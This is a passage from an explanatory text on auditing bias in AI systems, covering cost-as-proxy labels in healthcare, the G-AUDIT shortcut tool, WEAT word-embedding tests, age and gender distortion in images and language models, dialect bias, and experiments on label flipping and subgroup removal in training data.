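The 46.5% is the result of swaps that removed the health gap completely. The swaps used each patient's actual health in the year being predicted, which is not available when the prediction is made, so replacing cost with a closer measure of need may not be enough to remove the gap. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) slightly overstates the finding by presenting the 46.5% as the result of that replacement.

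The researchers also trained three new models in the same way, each with a different label. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3% for risk.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
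| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients, which matters to a health system that mainly wants to save money. But the programme was meant to help people with complex needs, and the model trained on chronic conditions was both better overall and fairer for that purpose.

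Doctors corrected very little of the problem, much less than a better label would have. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients predicted to have the most chronic conditions by the new model would have raised this to 29.2%.

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then kept the same patients, features and training method but used a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

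Hospitals' use of cost as a proxy for need is measurement bias, as is courts' use of arrests as a proxy for crimes. Ragnedda and Ruiu conclude that auditors should ask who chose a model's objective and why. Auditors who accepted cost as the right objective would have found the scores fair.

### G-AUDIT and hidden clues in the data

Obermeyer's team knew which label to suspect. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) presents G-AUDIT, a tool for searching more widely. It looks for *shortcuts*, clues that a model could use to predict the label without learning anything about the disease. The researchers work at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration, and their study has since appeared in *npj Digital Medicine*, according to ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026).

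G-AUDIT gives each recorded attribute two scores. *Utility* measures how much the attribute reveals about the label. For an attribute A and a label Y, it is based on their mutual information,

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains once A is known. The tool adjusts the result for chance and for the number of categories. A score of 0 means that knowing the attribute doesn't help at all, and 1 means that it gives the label away.

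*Detectability* measures how well a model could work out the attribute from the data. The auditor splits the dataset into parts, trains a second model on all but one of them to predict the attribute, such as the patient's age, from the image, and then runs it on the part left out. The auditor repeats this, leaving out a different part each time, until every image has a prediction. The score is based on the mutual information between the predictions and the true values.

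A disease can change how an image looks, so if cancer is more common in older patients, a model could predict someone's age from the cancer itself. The auditor therefore trains separate models on the malignant and benign images. Splitting the data by label would be a mistake where the data determine the label instead. Drenkow and colleagues give the example of wounds and disease as two unrelated causes of death. Among patients who died, those without wounds are more likely to have had a disease, so looking only at deaths creates a link between the two that doesn't otherwise exist.

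They tested G-AUDIT on ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 images of skin lesions labelled malignant or benign.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of image | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the size of the original image scored highest on both measures, although the researchers had resized every image before the test. Neither causes cancer, but they may indicate which clinic took the picture and with what camera. According to ICT&health, one clinic treated mainly high-risk patients, while another was a general dermatology practice with far fewer cancers. One of the clinics also often put a ruler next to the lesion. A model could learn to associate the camera or the ruler with cancer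 and then do badly on phone photographs.

Drenkow and colleagues estimated the possible damage by adding an artificial mark to the images and making it about as informative as the real attributes. They trained a model on these images, then reversed the link between the mark and the disease in the test images. The model's AUC fell by about 0.2, which is an approximate upper limit because real test data would rarely reverse a link completely.

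An attribute can score high because it is medically relevant, as age may be for skin cancer, so a high score does not prove discrimination. The researchers say that experts still have to judge what the tool flags. A clinic's choice of camera is a flaw in the dataset, but using that camera does not treat a patient unfairly. Whether the flaw harms one group more than another depends on which patients go to which clinic.

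Low scores don't rule out discrimination either. The utility of 0.000 for skin colour means that it gave almost no information about the labels among the images with complete records. It doesn't show that doctors diagnosed dark-skinned patients correctly, or that the dataset has enough of them for a model to work well. The detectability of 0.424 shows that a model could partly recognise skin colour, so it could still behave differently for patients with different skin colours.

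Utility can also be tiny when a gap is large enough to matter. At Berkeley, the admission rates for men and women differed by nearly 10 points and failed the four-fifths rule, but the mutual information between sex and admission was only about 0.006 bits. About 1 bit would mean that sex fully determined the result. G-AUDIT adjusts its scores, so they are not exactly comparable with this figure, but an auditor looking for discrimination should calculate the label-rate gaps as well.

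A second test used 5,201 passages from medical records, labelled for whether doctors had described patients in stigmatising language. For two of the three kinds of language, the medical specialty was more informative about the label than the patient's race or sex. But about 95% of patients in the children's department were Black, and all patients in obstetrics and gynaecology were female. A model that relied on specialty could therefore treat patients differently by race or sex without using either directly.

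G-AUDIT examines only the data, so it can't establish whether a particular model has taken a shortcut. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* describes a way to check this by changing how strongly an attribute, such as age, is linked to the diagnosis. In a set of chest X-rays, patients with fluid around the lungs were on average about three years older than those without. The researchers removed some older patients without fluid and some younger patients with it, until the difference was 11.2 years. Models trained on the altered data encoded age more strongly, as one would expect if they were using it as a shortcut.

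Such tests can raise false alarms. *ShortKit-ML*, which presents a toolkit for finding shortcuts in medical images, tested 12 detection methods on artificial data, and three of them flagged a shortcut where there was none. Requiring at least seven methods to agree removed the false alarms, but that rule would miss a weak real shortcut, which only five methods flagged.

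## Measuring stereotypes absorbed from text and images

Admission and loan records include each decision, so an auditor can compare the outcomes for men and women. Collections of novels or photographs don't record decisions, so the auditor measures associations instead, such as how closely "nurse" is linked with "she", and then has to decide what to compare them with.

### The Word Embedding Association Test

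Many of these measurements use word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. GloVe, a common method, gives each word about 300 numbers based on the words that appear near it. Words with similar neighbours get similar lists. Researchers treat each list as an arrow and measure how similar two words are by the cosine of the angle between their arrows, which is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

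*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) introduced the *Word Embedding Association Test* (WEAT), modelled on a psychological test that times how quickly people pair concepts. People pair flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant words faster than the reverse. WEAT uses the cosine similarity between word vectors in place of reaction time.

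The test needs two sets of target words, X and Y, and two sets of attribute words, A and B. Each target word w gets the score

s(w, A, B) = average cosine of w with the words in A − average cosine of w with the words in B.

The effect size, d, compares the two sets of targets:

d = (average s in X − average s in Y) / standard deviation of s over all target words.

In this invented example, A is a list of male words and B a list of female words.

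| Target word | Set | Similarity to male words | Similarity to female words | Score s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | X | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Mechanic | X | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Carpenter | X | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Dancer | Y | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Librarian | Y | 0.25 | 0.35 | −0.10 |
| Nurse | Y | 0.20 | 0.45 | −0.25 |

The average score is 0.133 in X and −0.083 in Y, and the standard deviation of all six scores is 0.155. The effect size is therefore 0.217/0.155, or 1.40. The highest possible value is 2 (Caliskan et al., 2016 draft).

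A *permutation test* checks whether chance could explain the result. The auditor regroups the six words into two sets of three in all 20 possible ways and counts how many groupings produce a difference at least as large as the real one. Two do here, the real grouping and the one that swaps "carpenter" and "dancer". The p-value is 2/20, or 0.10, so six words are too few to rule out chance. Eight words in each set would give 12,870 groupings.

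The effect size depends only on how the scores differ from one another. If every score in the table rose by 0.30, all six words would be closer to the male words, but d would still be 1.40. An auditor should therefore report the individual scores as well.

Caliskan and colleagues took their word lists from the psychological studies and tested GloVe embeddings built from 840 billion words of web text. They replicated every human association they tried. Flowers were closer than insects to pleasant words (effect size d = 1.50), and European American names were closer than African American names to pleasant words (1.41). Male names were closer than female names to words about careers rather than family (1.81). The human test of careers and family had an effect size of 0.72, but the two figures can't be compared directly because the human one describes variation between people and the embedding's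 describes variation between words.

*A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that WEAT systematically overestimates bias. WEAT also detects only the biases that researchers think to test for. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) gives the example of an American expert who might not think to check Indian surnames for caste bias. The paper presents a program that generates tests automatically, and the biases this program found largely matched human stereotypes.

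### A century of occupations in print

An association between "nurse" and "she" may simply reflect who works as a nurse. Across 50 occupations, Caliskan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between an occupation's association with female words and the percentage of its American workers who were women in 2015.

Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018), in *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, extended the comparison back to 1910, using a separate embedding for each decade built from American books and other texts of the time. For each occupation, they measured how much closer its name was to words for one sex than to words for the other, then compared the result with census figures.

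These occupations' average association with men weakened from the 1950s to the 1990s, as women's share of them rose. A single formula for all the decades explained 24% of the variation in the scores, and adding a separate adjustment for each decade raised this only to 30%. Garg and colleagues conclude that a given score corresponded to roughly the same share of women in any decade. But with three-quarters of the variation unexplained, the scores are much better for tracking broad trends than for estimating how many women worked in one occupation.

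The method worked less well for ethnicity. In an embedding of Google News articles, women's share of an occupation explained about half of the variation in its gender score. The corresponding figures were 28% for Hispanic people and 7% for Asian people. The researchers identified ethnic groups by surname, so they couldn't study Black Americans, who share many surnames with White Americans.

In every decade, the historical embeddings also placed occupations with equal numbers of men and women in the census closer to male words than to female words. Garg and colleagues' 2017 draft measured women's shares on a different scale and reported almost no such bias, so this result may depend on the scale.

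The draft has stronger evidence that text exaggerates, because its Google News embedding matched people's beliefs about occupations more closely than it matched who worked in them. Online workers rated how stereotypically male or female each occupation was. Their ratings explained 66% of the variation in the embedding's scores, while real employment shares explained 41%. When both were used together, the ratings still predicted the scores, but the employment shares no longer added anything significant.

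### Reflection, distortion and amplification

Suppose women hold 20% of engineering jobs. A model's association between engineering and men can match that imbalance, exaggerate it because the source text does, or become stronger than it was in the text when the model learns from it.

| | Women among real engineers | Women among engineers in the text | Women among engineers the model describes |
|---|---|---|---|
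| Reflection | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Distortion | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Amplification | 20% | 20% | 10% |

*Reflection* is historical bias if the 20% figure is accurate but causes harm. *Distortion* is closer to representation or measurement bias, because the text is an inaccurate record of who does the job. *Amplification* happens in the model. For example, a model that always picks the more likely pronoun for an engineer will write "he" every time, so women's share falls from 20% to zero.

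Each case needs a different repair. Better-chosen text could correct distortion but would not stop a model from always picking the likelier pronoun. An auditor who compares only the model's output with the census can't tell distortion from amplification, since in both cases the output shows 10% and the census 20%. Telling them apart requires counting engineers in the training text, which developers often keep private.

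The method used to build an embedding can also change the strength of an association. *Are We Consistently Biased?* (2019) compared several methods and found significant bias on every WEAT test for GloVe embeddings, but on only some of the tests for CBOW and fastText embeddings.

The choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion. Garg's embedding is distorted when compared with employment but fairly accurate when compared with public opinion. If the baseline is equal numbers of men and women, all three rows of the table are biased. An auditor therefore has to name and defend the baseline, as with the image search for "CEO".

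*Race and Gender in LLM-Generated Personas* (2025), an audit of the fictional people that language models invent for 41 occupations, points out that models can also distort by over-representing a group. It cites Google's Gemini image generator, which produced pictures of people of colour as Nazi soldiers. A test that measures only the under-representation of women or minorities would score such pictures as an improvement.

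### Women's ages online

Stereotypes about age are easier to check than most because official statistics record age. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) studied nearly 1.4 million images and videos and nine language models. American census data show no systematic age difference between men and women at work, but women were represented as younger than men in every source they studied.

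The largest set came from Google Images. The researchers searched for 3,495 social categories, such as "doctor" and "neighbour", and collected the top 100 images for each. Three online workers judged the gender of each face and placed it in one of seven age bands. Other sources gave the true ages of celebrities, calculated from their birth dates and when the photographs were taken.

| Source | How the researchers knew the ages | How much younger women were on average |
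|---|---|---|
| Google Images, social categories | Human judgement | 0.37 of an age band |
| Wikipedia, social categories | Human judgement | 0.71 of an age band |
| IMDb (a film database), celebrities | Birth and photo dates | 6.5 years |
| Wikipedia, celebrities | Birth and photo dates | 3.3 years |
| Google Images, celebrities | Birth and photo dates | 5.4 years |

The gaps in the first two rows can't be converted directly into years because the age bands vary in width, with one covering ages 18 to 24 and another 35 to 54. The celebrity figures are useful because make-up and photo filters can't affect them. But they may accurately reflect a film industry that prefers younger women, in which case they misrepresent only working people in general.

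The comparison with the census is the best evidence of distortion. No official figures give age by both gender and occupation, so Guilbeault and colleagues matched 867 categories to five broad industries. In sales, services and production, women were older than men in every year from 2019 to 2023, yet Google's images showed men as older. An accurate sample of workers would not reverse the real pattern. But five industries are a very coarse baseline. The images for "surgeon", for example, could match the ages of real surgeons even if the average for the whole industry did not match.

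The researchers found a similar pattern in text. In GPT-2 Large, an older OpenAI model, they measured how close each category was to male rather than female language, and to old rather than young. The two scores had a correlation of 0.87, and eight other models gave similar results. The scores are not in years, so they show that the model associates women with youth but not the size of the implied age gap.

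The researchers also tested whether searching for images changes people's beliefs. Of 459 participants, some searched Google for pictures of occupations, while a control group searched for unrelated things such as apples. All then estimated the average age of people in various occupations. Those who had uploaded a picture of a woman gave estimates 5.5 years lower than those who had uploaded a picture of a man. This difference doesn't isolate the effect of the images, because participants chose their own pictures and people already held the stereotype. In the control group, those who thought of an occupation as mostly female guessed 2.2 years younger. After adjusting for the occupation and the participant, the researchers found that searching for images widened this gap by 0.84 years, a better estimate of the images' effect.

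### ChatGPT's résumés

In June 2024, Guilbeault and colleagues had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini, write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations, using 16 female and 16 male names matched for popularity, ethnicity and the age they suggest. On average, the women in these résumés were 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 years less experience. Applicants in résumés written without a name were older than the women and younger than the men.

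ChatGPT then scored each résumé from 1 to 100. Older applicants got higher scores. Young women scored higher than young men, but each extra year of age raised men's scores by 0.04 points more than women's. Over 30 years that adds up to 1.2 points, which is small but could matter if an employer interviews only the top few of many similar applicants.

The scoring test doesn't isolate the effect of gender, because ChatGPT had already given the men more experience. A recruiter who ignored gender might also have scored their résumés higher. To separate the effect of gender from that of experience, researchers would have to submit the same résumé under a man's name and a woman's.

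The results show distortion, since real workers have no such age gap, but they don't establish amplification, which is how Guilbeault and colleagues describe them. Nobody outside OpenAI can measure the gap in ChatGPT's training text, and 1.6 years is smaller than any of the celebrity gaps, so the model might have reduced the gap it learned. In a commentary on the study, quoted in Nature Asia (2025), Ana Macanovic makes the more cautious point that AI models actively reproduce such perceptions and don't merely inherit them.

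### Changing only a name or a dialect

A *paired-prompt test* gives a model the same text twice with one detail changed. Suppose an auditor submits 500 résumés to a screening model, each once under a man's name and once under a woman's. The model recommends an interview under both names for 300 résumés and under neither for 150. It recommends 35 only under the man's name and 15 only under the woman's. The selection rates are 67% and 63%, an impact ratio of 0.94, which passes the four-fifths rule. But if the name made no difference, the 50 résumés with mixed results would split this unevenly less than one time in 100. The test can detect a small effect of the name that a comparison of different men and women would probably miss.

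Auditors need to test many names, because a single name can also suggest a person's age, class or ethnicity. They also have to vary the wording of the prompt, since small changes can alter a model's answers.

Dialect can reveal a speaker's likely race even when no name is given. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues tested the effect of dialect in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), using 2,019 tweets in African American English and a translation of each into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up", and its translation begins "I am so happy when I wake up". The researchers put each version into a prompt about what a person who says this tends to be like, and compared the probabilities a language model gave to words such as "intelligent" and "lazy". They repeated the test with tweets that did not match in meaning,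 because people who speak different dialects tend to write about different things.

A study tested 12 versions of five language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The models linked African American English with more negative adjectives than people had chosen for African Americans in any survey since 1933. They matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs, such as cook or guard, and speakers of standard English with jobs such as professor or economist. In invented trials where a tweet was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. When the defendant was guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases for speakers of African American English and 22.8% for speakers of standard English.

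To check whether the models penalise any non-standard writing, Hofmann and colleagues also ran the test on Appalachian English and on text with random errors. They found that neither a general bias against dialects nor a bias against errors could account for the results. A more serious limitation is that the models decided each case from one tweet, which no court does. The trials show that dialect can change a model's choice when the model has almost no other information, and the effect might be much smaller with a full case file.

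When the researchers asked about African Americans directly, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave only positive adjectives. Developers had trained both models, but not GPT-3, on human feedback, in which people rate answers and the model learns to produce ones they prefer. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average favourability of the adjectives for African Americans rose from 0.22 in GPT-3 to 1.05 in GPT-3.5. For speakers of the dialect, it was −1.15 in GPT-3 and −1.03 in GPT-3.5, a difference that chance could explain. Larger models processed the dialect better than smaller ones but had stronger negative associations with it.

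Asking a model to give an opinion of a group is therefore a poor test of how it will treat the group's members. For the same reason, removing offensive words from the training data may not help much. Guilbeault's team also criticised companies for relying too heavily on simple filters, according to Stanford University (2025).

These percentages come from older models. OpenAI has replaced GPT-4 with several generations of newer models, and even Guilbeault's study, published in October 2025, tested a model from 16 months earlier. An employer can't assume that a current model has the same biases, or that its developer has removed them. The tests are easy to repeat, so the employer should run them on the version it plans to use, with its own prompts and typical documents.

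### Do association scores predict what a model does?

Critics of WEAT and similar tests argue that word-association scores are a poor guide to how a finished system will behave. An embedding that links "engineer" with men may be harmless in a program that sorts letters by topic but could do a lot of harm in one that ranks applicants. Developers also train models further for each task, which can weaken an association or stop the system from using it. The scores often change with the embedding method or the word list, so they can't predict behavior precisely.

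The tests can also be defended as a way to study the culture recorded in text, which is how Caliskan and Garg used them. Their comparisons with employment figures are good evidence that the scores measure something real. That supports using WEAT to examine a collection of text, but it doesn't show that a model with a score of 1.4 will treat women worse than one with a score of 0.7.

Another reply is that biased associations and biased decisions often occur together. The models in Hofmann's study linked African American English with negative adjectives and also assigned its speakers worse jobs and harsher sentences. But the study measured both in much the same way, from the probabilities the models assigned to words that might follow a tweet, which weakens the agreement as evidence. A better test would score many models for biased associations and check whether those with the worst scores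 also made the most unequal decisions on real tasks.

Association tests are still useful because developers can run them on a collection of text before building anything with it. A high score is a reason to examine the text closely and to plan paired-prompt tests on the same stereotype. A low score is less informative, because the result can depend on how the test is worded. GPT-4, for example, would have passed a test that asked about African Americans by name but failed one that used their dialect.

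## Experiments on how much each bias changes a model's errors

A shortage of records or a prejudiced label matters only if it changes a model's errors. Researchers can measure the effect by adding a known flaw to training data, then comparing the resulting model's errors with those of a model trained on the original data.

In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Marina Ceccon and colleagues tested the common view that models are unfair mainly because their training data leave people out. They concluded that researchers overemphasise missing groups and that biased labels do more harm. Their experiments are good evidence about labels but much weaker evidence that missing groups are unimportant.

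### Removing a group or flipping its labels

Ceccon's team used seven datasets. Five are tables, listed here with what is predicted from each: Adult (who earns more than $50,000), Compas (which defendants reoffend), Crime (which communities have little violent crime), Folktables (who has a job) and German (who is a good credit risk). The other two are collections of medical images: the NIH's chest X-rays and Fitzpatrick17k, which contains photographs of skin conditions. The team used Adult twice, once to compare women with men and once to compare unmarried people with married people.

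The researchers either removed a share, u, of the disadvantaged group from the training data or changed a share, f, of that group's positive labels to negative. Each share was 0%, 20%, 80% or 100%. They trained every model ten times and left the test data unaltered, so a model trained without any women still had to classify women.

The table gives the average equal opportunity gap, which is the advantaged group's true positive rate minus the disadvantaged group's. The last column, sAUC, measures how well the other features predict a person's group.

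| Dataset and disadvantaged group | Original data | Group removed | 20% of positives flipped | All positives flipped | sAUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, women | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Adult, unmarried people | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| Compas, Black defendants | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Crime, non-white communities | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Folktables, non-white people | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
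| German, people aged 25 or under | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| NIH, women | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Fitzpatrick17k, people with dark skin | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.89 |

Removing the whole group significantly widened the gap in only two of the eight comparisons, both between women and men. On the Adult dataset, removing 80% of the women widened the gap only from 0.08 to 0.09, so nearly all the harm came from removing the last 20%.

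Removing unmarried people from the Adult dataset's training data narrowed the gap. Only 7% of unmarried people in the dataset earned more than $50,000, compared with 45% of married people. A model trained only on married people could not learn this difference, which is probably why it recognised 37% of the unmarried high earners instead of 29%.

Flipping labels did far more damage. After the researchers flipped every positive label for women in Adult, the model correctly identified 60% of high-earning men but only 5% of high-earning women. Real data is unlikely to mislabel every successful member of a group, so flipping 20% of the positive labels is a more realistic test. Flipping 20% significantly widened the gap in four comparisons, and on Adult it harmed women as much as removing all of them from the data did.

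The gap can also hide harm. The positive label in Compas means that a defendant did not reoffend. Flipping all of Black defendants' positive labels lowered the true positive rate from 68% to 7% for Black defendants and from 85% to 22% for white defendants. The gap shrank from 0.17 to 0.15, even though the model now wrongly predicted that most of the people in each group who did not reoffend would do so. Another type of model predicted that practically everyone would reoffend, which gave a gap of zero.

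Ceccon and colleagues also combined the two flaws. With 20% of the positive labels flipped, the gap was smaller in six of the eight comparisons when the group was left out altogether than when it was included. They conclude that omitting a group may sometimes be better than training on bad labels for it. The results don't fully support this conclusion, because only the change for unmarried people was larger than its standard deviation, and removing that group had narrowed the gap even with the original labels.

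### Why proxies make bad labels more harmful

sAUC is the AUC of a second model trained to predict each person's group from the other features. It is similar to G-AUDIT's detectability score. In the four comparisons with an sAUC above 0.9, flipping all the positives produced gaps of 0.48 to 0.67. In the other four, the largest gap was 0.28.

The researchers then removed the strongest proxies from Adult and Folktables one at a time. As sAUC fell, flipped labels widened the gap less, especially on Adult, which had stronger proxies to begin with.

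Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, explain the reason with a basic rule of probability. If y is the label, x the features or image, and a the group, then

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, a) × p(a | x), summed over the groups.

The last term is the probability that a person with these features belongs to each group. If this probability is close to 0 or 1, a model can learn a separate rule for each group. Otherwise, the model has to learn a mixture of those rules.

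Suppose that 80% of both male and female loan applicants with a certain profile repay, and a lender approves anyone whose estimated chance of repaying is at least 70%. Women are 30% of these applicants, and the records wrongly list a quarter of the women who repaid as defaulters, so only 60% of women appear to have repaid. A model that can tell the sexes apart estimates 80% for men and 60% for women, so the lender refuses all the women. A model that can't tell them apart estimates 74% for everyone, so the lender approves them all. But if the records listed every woman as a defaulter, this second model's estimate would fall to 56% and the lender would refuse everyone, much as happened to the Compas defendants.

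Jones and Glocker tested whether mislabelling one patient group does more harm when a model can easily tell the groups apart, using 11 combinations of medical images and patient groups. Sex was hardest to predict from photographs of the retina (AUC 0.64) and easiest from chest X-rays (0.99). For each combination, they randomly mislabelled 25% of one group's positive cases as negative, trained ten models on the altered labels and ten on the original ones, and tested all of them on unaltered data. They found no significant loss of accuracy where the AUC for predicting the group was below 0.9. Above that, accuracy fell more for the mislabelled group as the groups became easier to tell apart.

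The 0.9 boundary is uncertain. All six combinations above it were chest X-rays, and all five below it were photographs of eyes or skin, so the type of image or the size of the dataset could explain part of the difference. Ceccon's team also found significant harm on Fitzpatrick17k, where sAUC was 0.89, after flipping only 20% of the positives. Jones and Glocker used the same dataset but divided skin colours differently and measured accuracy rather than the true positive rate.

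### The Data Bias Profile

An auditor normally has only one dataset and doesn't know which labels are wrong. Ceccon and colleagues therefore propose three measures that need no outside data. Two of these are sAUC and the *representation difference*, their name for the gap between the two groups' shares of the dataset.

The third, the *separation difference*, is meant to detect label bias. The auditor trains a model on part of the dataset and checks how well it ranks positives above negatives in the rest. Suppose it ranks a random positive above a random negative 85% of the time among men and 79% among women, a difference of 6 points. Suppose it also ranks a positive man above a negative woman 90% of the time, but a positive woman above a negative man only 70%, a difference of 20 points. The separation difference is the average of these two differences, 13 points. Random errors in women's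 labels should raise it because they make positive women harder to distinguish from negatives.

The researchers tested the measures by adding each bias separately. To create a proxy, they added a feature made up of the person's group plus random noise, and reduced the noise to make the proxy stronger. On nearly all the datasets, each measure rose with the bias it was designed for and stayed fairly steady when they added the others. But on Compas, the separation difference barely changed when they flipped labels.

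The *Data Bias Profile* reports the three measures together so developers can choose a suitable repair. For unmarried people in the Adult dataset, the profile indicated strong proxies and considerable label bias. Dropping the feature most correlated with marital status greatly reduced the model's unfairness. The same repair made almost no difference on Folktables, where the proxies were weak.

In this example, the separation difference may be high only because far fewer unmarried people earned more than $50,000, which is what Adult's label records. There is no obvious reason why the label should be less accurate for them. Ceccon and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to distinguish biased data from accurate data that contain real differences between groups. An auditor who finds a high separation difference still has to check the labels against a better measure. The profile also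 has no thresholds for acceptable bias, so it is better for comparing datasets than for approving one.

### What the removal test leaves open

Ceccon's "unbiased" test sets were those the researchers had not altered, but the original labels may already have been biased. For example, Compas labels depend partly on whom police arrest, and a computer program extracted the NIH labels from radiologists' reports. The first column of results therefore can't be treated as a baseline free of label bias.

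Some of the results are also too noisy to show that removal is harmless. The German dataset has 1,000 records, and the test set contained only 100 of them. About 19 of those people were aged 25 or under, and about 11 of the 19 were good credit risks. One changed prediction among those 11 would move the group's true positive rate by nine percentage points. The gap with the original data was 0.07, and its standard deviation was 0.13, so the test could easily have missed a harmful change.

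In a large dataset, removing 80% of a group may still leave many people. A standard version of Adult's training data has 10,771 women, so removing 80% of them leaves more than 2,000, far above the usual coverage thresholds. The result for Adult is therefore weak evidence about a hospital with 30 patients from a group.

Removing a group should also do the most harm when features relate to outcomes differently for its members. Adult has a "relationship" column with separate entries for husbands and wives, so a model trained only on men has hardly any examples of wives. This may partly explain why removing women from Adult did so much more harm than removing non-white people from Folktables.

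### Predicting when a group's share matters

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, looked for a way to predict which groups need to be in a model's training data. They varied a group's share of the data from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points while keeping the total number of records the same, whereas Ceccon's team made the training set smaller whenever it removed people.

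In a simple experiment, a model had to classify pictures of red and green digits as odd or even. Changing the share of red pictures in the training data had almost no effect on accuracy, but accuracy on digits under 5 dropped sharply as their share fell. The model could ignore colour, but it couldn't learn from pictures of 6 and 8 that 2 is even.

Alloula and colleagues measure this difference inside the model. A neural network turns each picture into a list of numbers before making its prediction. The researchers calculate the total variation distance between two groups' lists, keeping positives and negatives separate. The distance was about twice as large between low and high digits as between red and green ones.

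They also proved a limit on how much the group's share can matter. Suppose developers retrain only the final layer of a model, using two datasets that differ only in the shares of the groups. If the distance is at most ε, the two versions' accuracies on group a satisfy

|Acc₁(a) − Acc₂(a)| ≤ 2ε + |Acc₁ − Acc₂|,

where Acc₁ and Acc₂ are their overall accuracies. If ε is 0.01 and the overall accuracies are equal, accuracy on the group can change by at most two points. If ε is 0.17, as it was for low and high digits, the limit is 34 points, which rules out very little.

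The distance was nonetheless a useful guide in experiments on chest X-rays, skin images and online comments, where groups with a larger distance were more sensitive to their share of the training data. A skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if its retraining data had none from that source, while a chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not it was retrained on them. Three common explanations did not predict these differences: that the group had been rare in the original training data, that the model had done badly on it, or that it had an unusual share of positives.

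Both models were trained on some examples from each group before retraining, so the tests probably underestimate the effect of leaving a group out from the start. When Alloula's team trained models from scratch, the effects were stronger, but the distance still predicted where they would occur.

In two large radiology models, balancing the retraining data by sex or race had little effect, but balancing it by imaging procedure or X-ray angle raised average group accuracy by two or three percentage points. A hospital could waste money recruiting equal numbers of men and women if it takes every X-ray from the same angle. However, the researchers used broad groups, such as white and non-white patients, and a small distance between two broad groups doesn't show that the models work well for every ethnic group within them. The researchers also warn that developers could misuse the method to avoid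 paying for data on marginalised groups.

### Men, women and chest X-rays

The best-known evidence that a group's share of the training data affects a model's errors comes from the same NIH X-rays that Ceccon used. In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) trained models to detect 14 chest diseases with women making up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the images. They kept the number of images fixed, gave men and women the same number of cases of each disease, and repeated the test on 20 random splits.

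Models trained on images of only one sex had a lower AUC on the other. Even when a sex made up 25% of the images, its average AUC was significantly lower than when both sexes were equally represented. A model trained on equal numbers did about as well on each sex as one trained on that sex alone, so replacing half the images in an all-female training set with images of men greatly raised the AUC for men without noticeably lowering it for women.

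The NIH result in Ceccon's table is in the same direction, since removing all the women widened the gap from 0.01 to 0.06. The studies differ more when some women remain. When Ceccon's team removed 80% of the women, the training set was about 15% female, and the gap of 0.03 was not significantly different from the original. Larrazabal and colleagues ran more repetitions and used a score that doesn't depend on a cut-off, so they could better detect a small effect. Ceccon's team also used only one image per patient, which may have changed the result. Alloula and colleagues cite two other studies, by Weng and colleagues and by Čevora and colleagues, in which adding women's images to medical datasets did not improve performance on women and sometimes reduced it.

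Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, compared groups without changing the data. They trained the same kind of model on three X-ray collections and tested each on patients from its own collection. Each cell gives a group's share of the collection, then the model's AUC for that group.

| Collection | Women | Men | Under 40 | 40 to 64 | 65 and over |
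|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 34%, 0.80 | 66%, 0.85 | 19%, 0.60 | 49%, 0.88 | 32%, 0.75 |
| NIH | 45%, 0.90 | 55%, 0.93 | 32%, 0.85 | 56%, 0.94 | 12%, 0.61 |
| PadChest | 53%, 0.91 | 47%, 0.96 | 6%, 0.68 | 31%, 0.97 | 63%, 0.82 |

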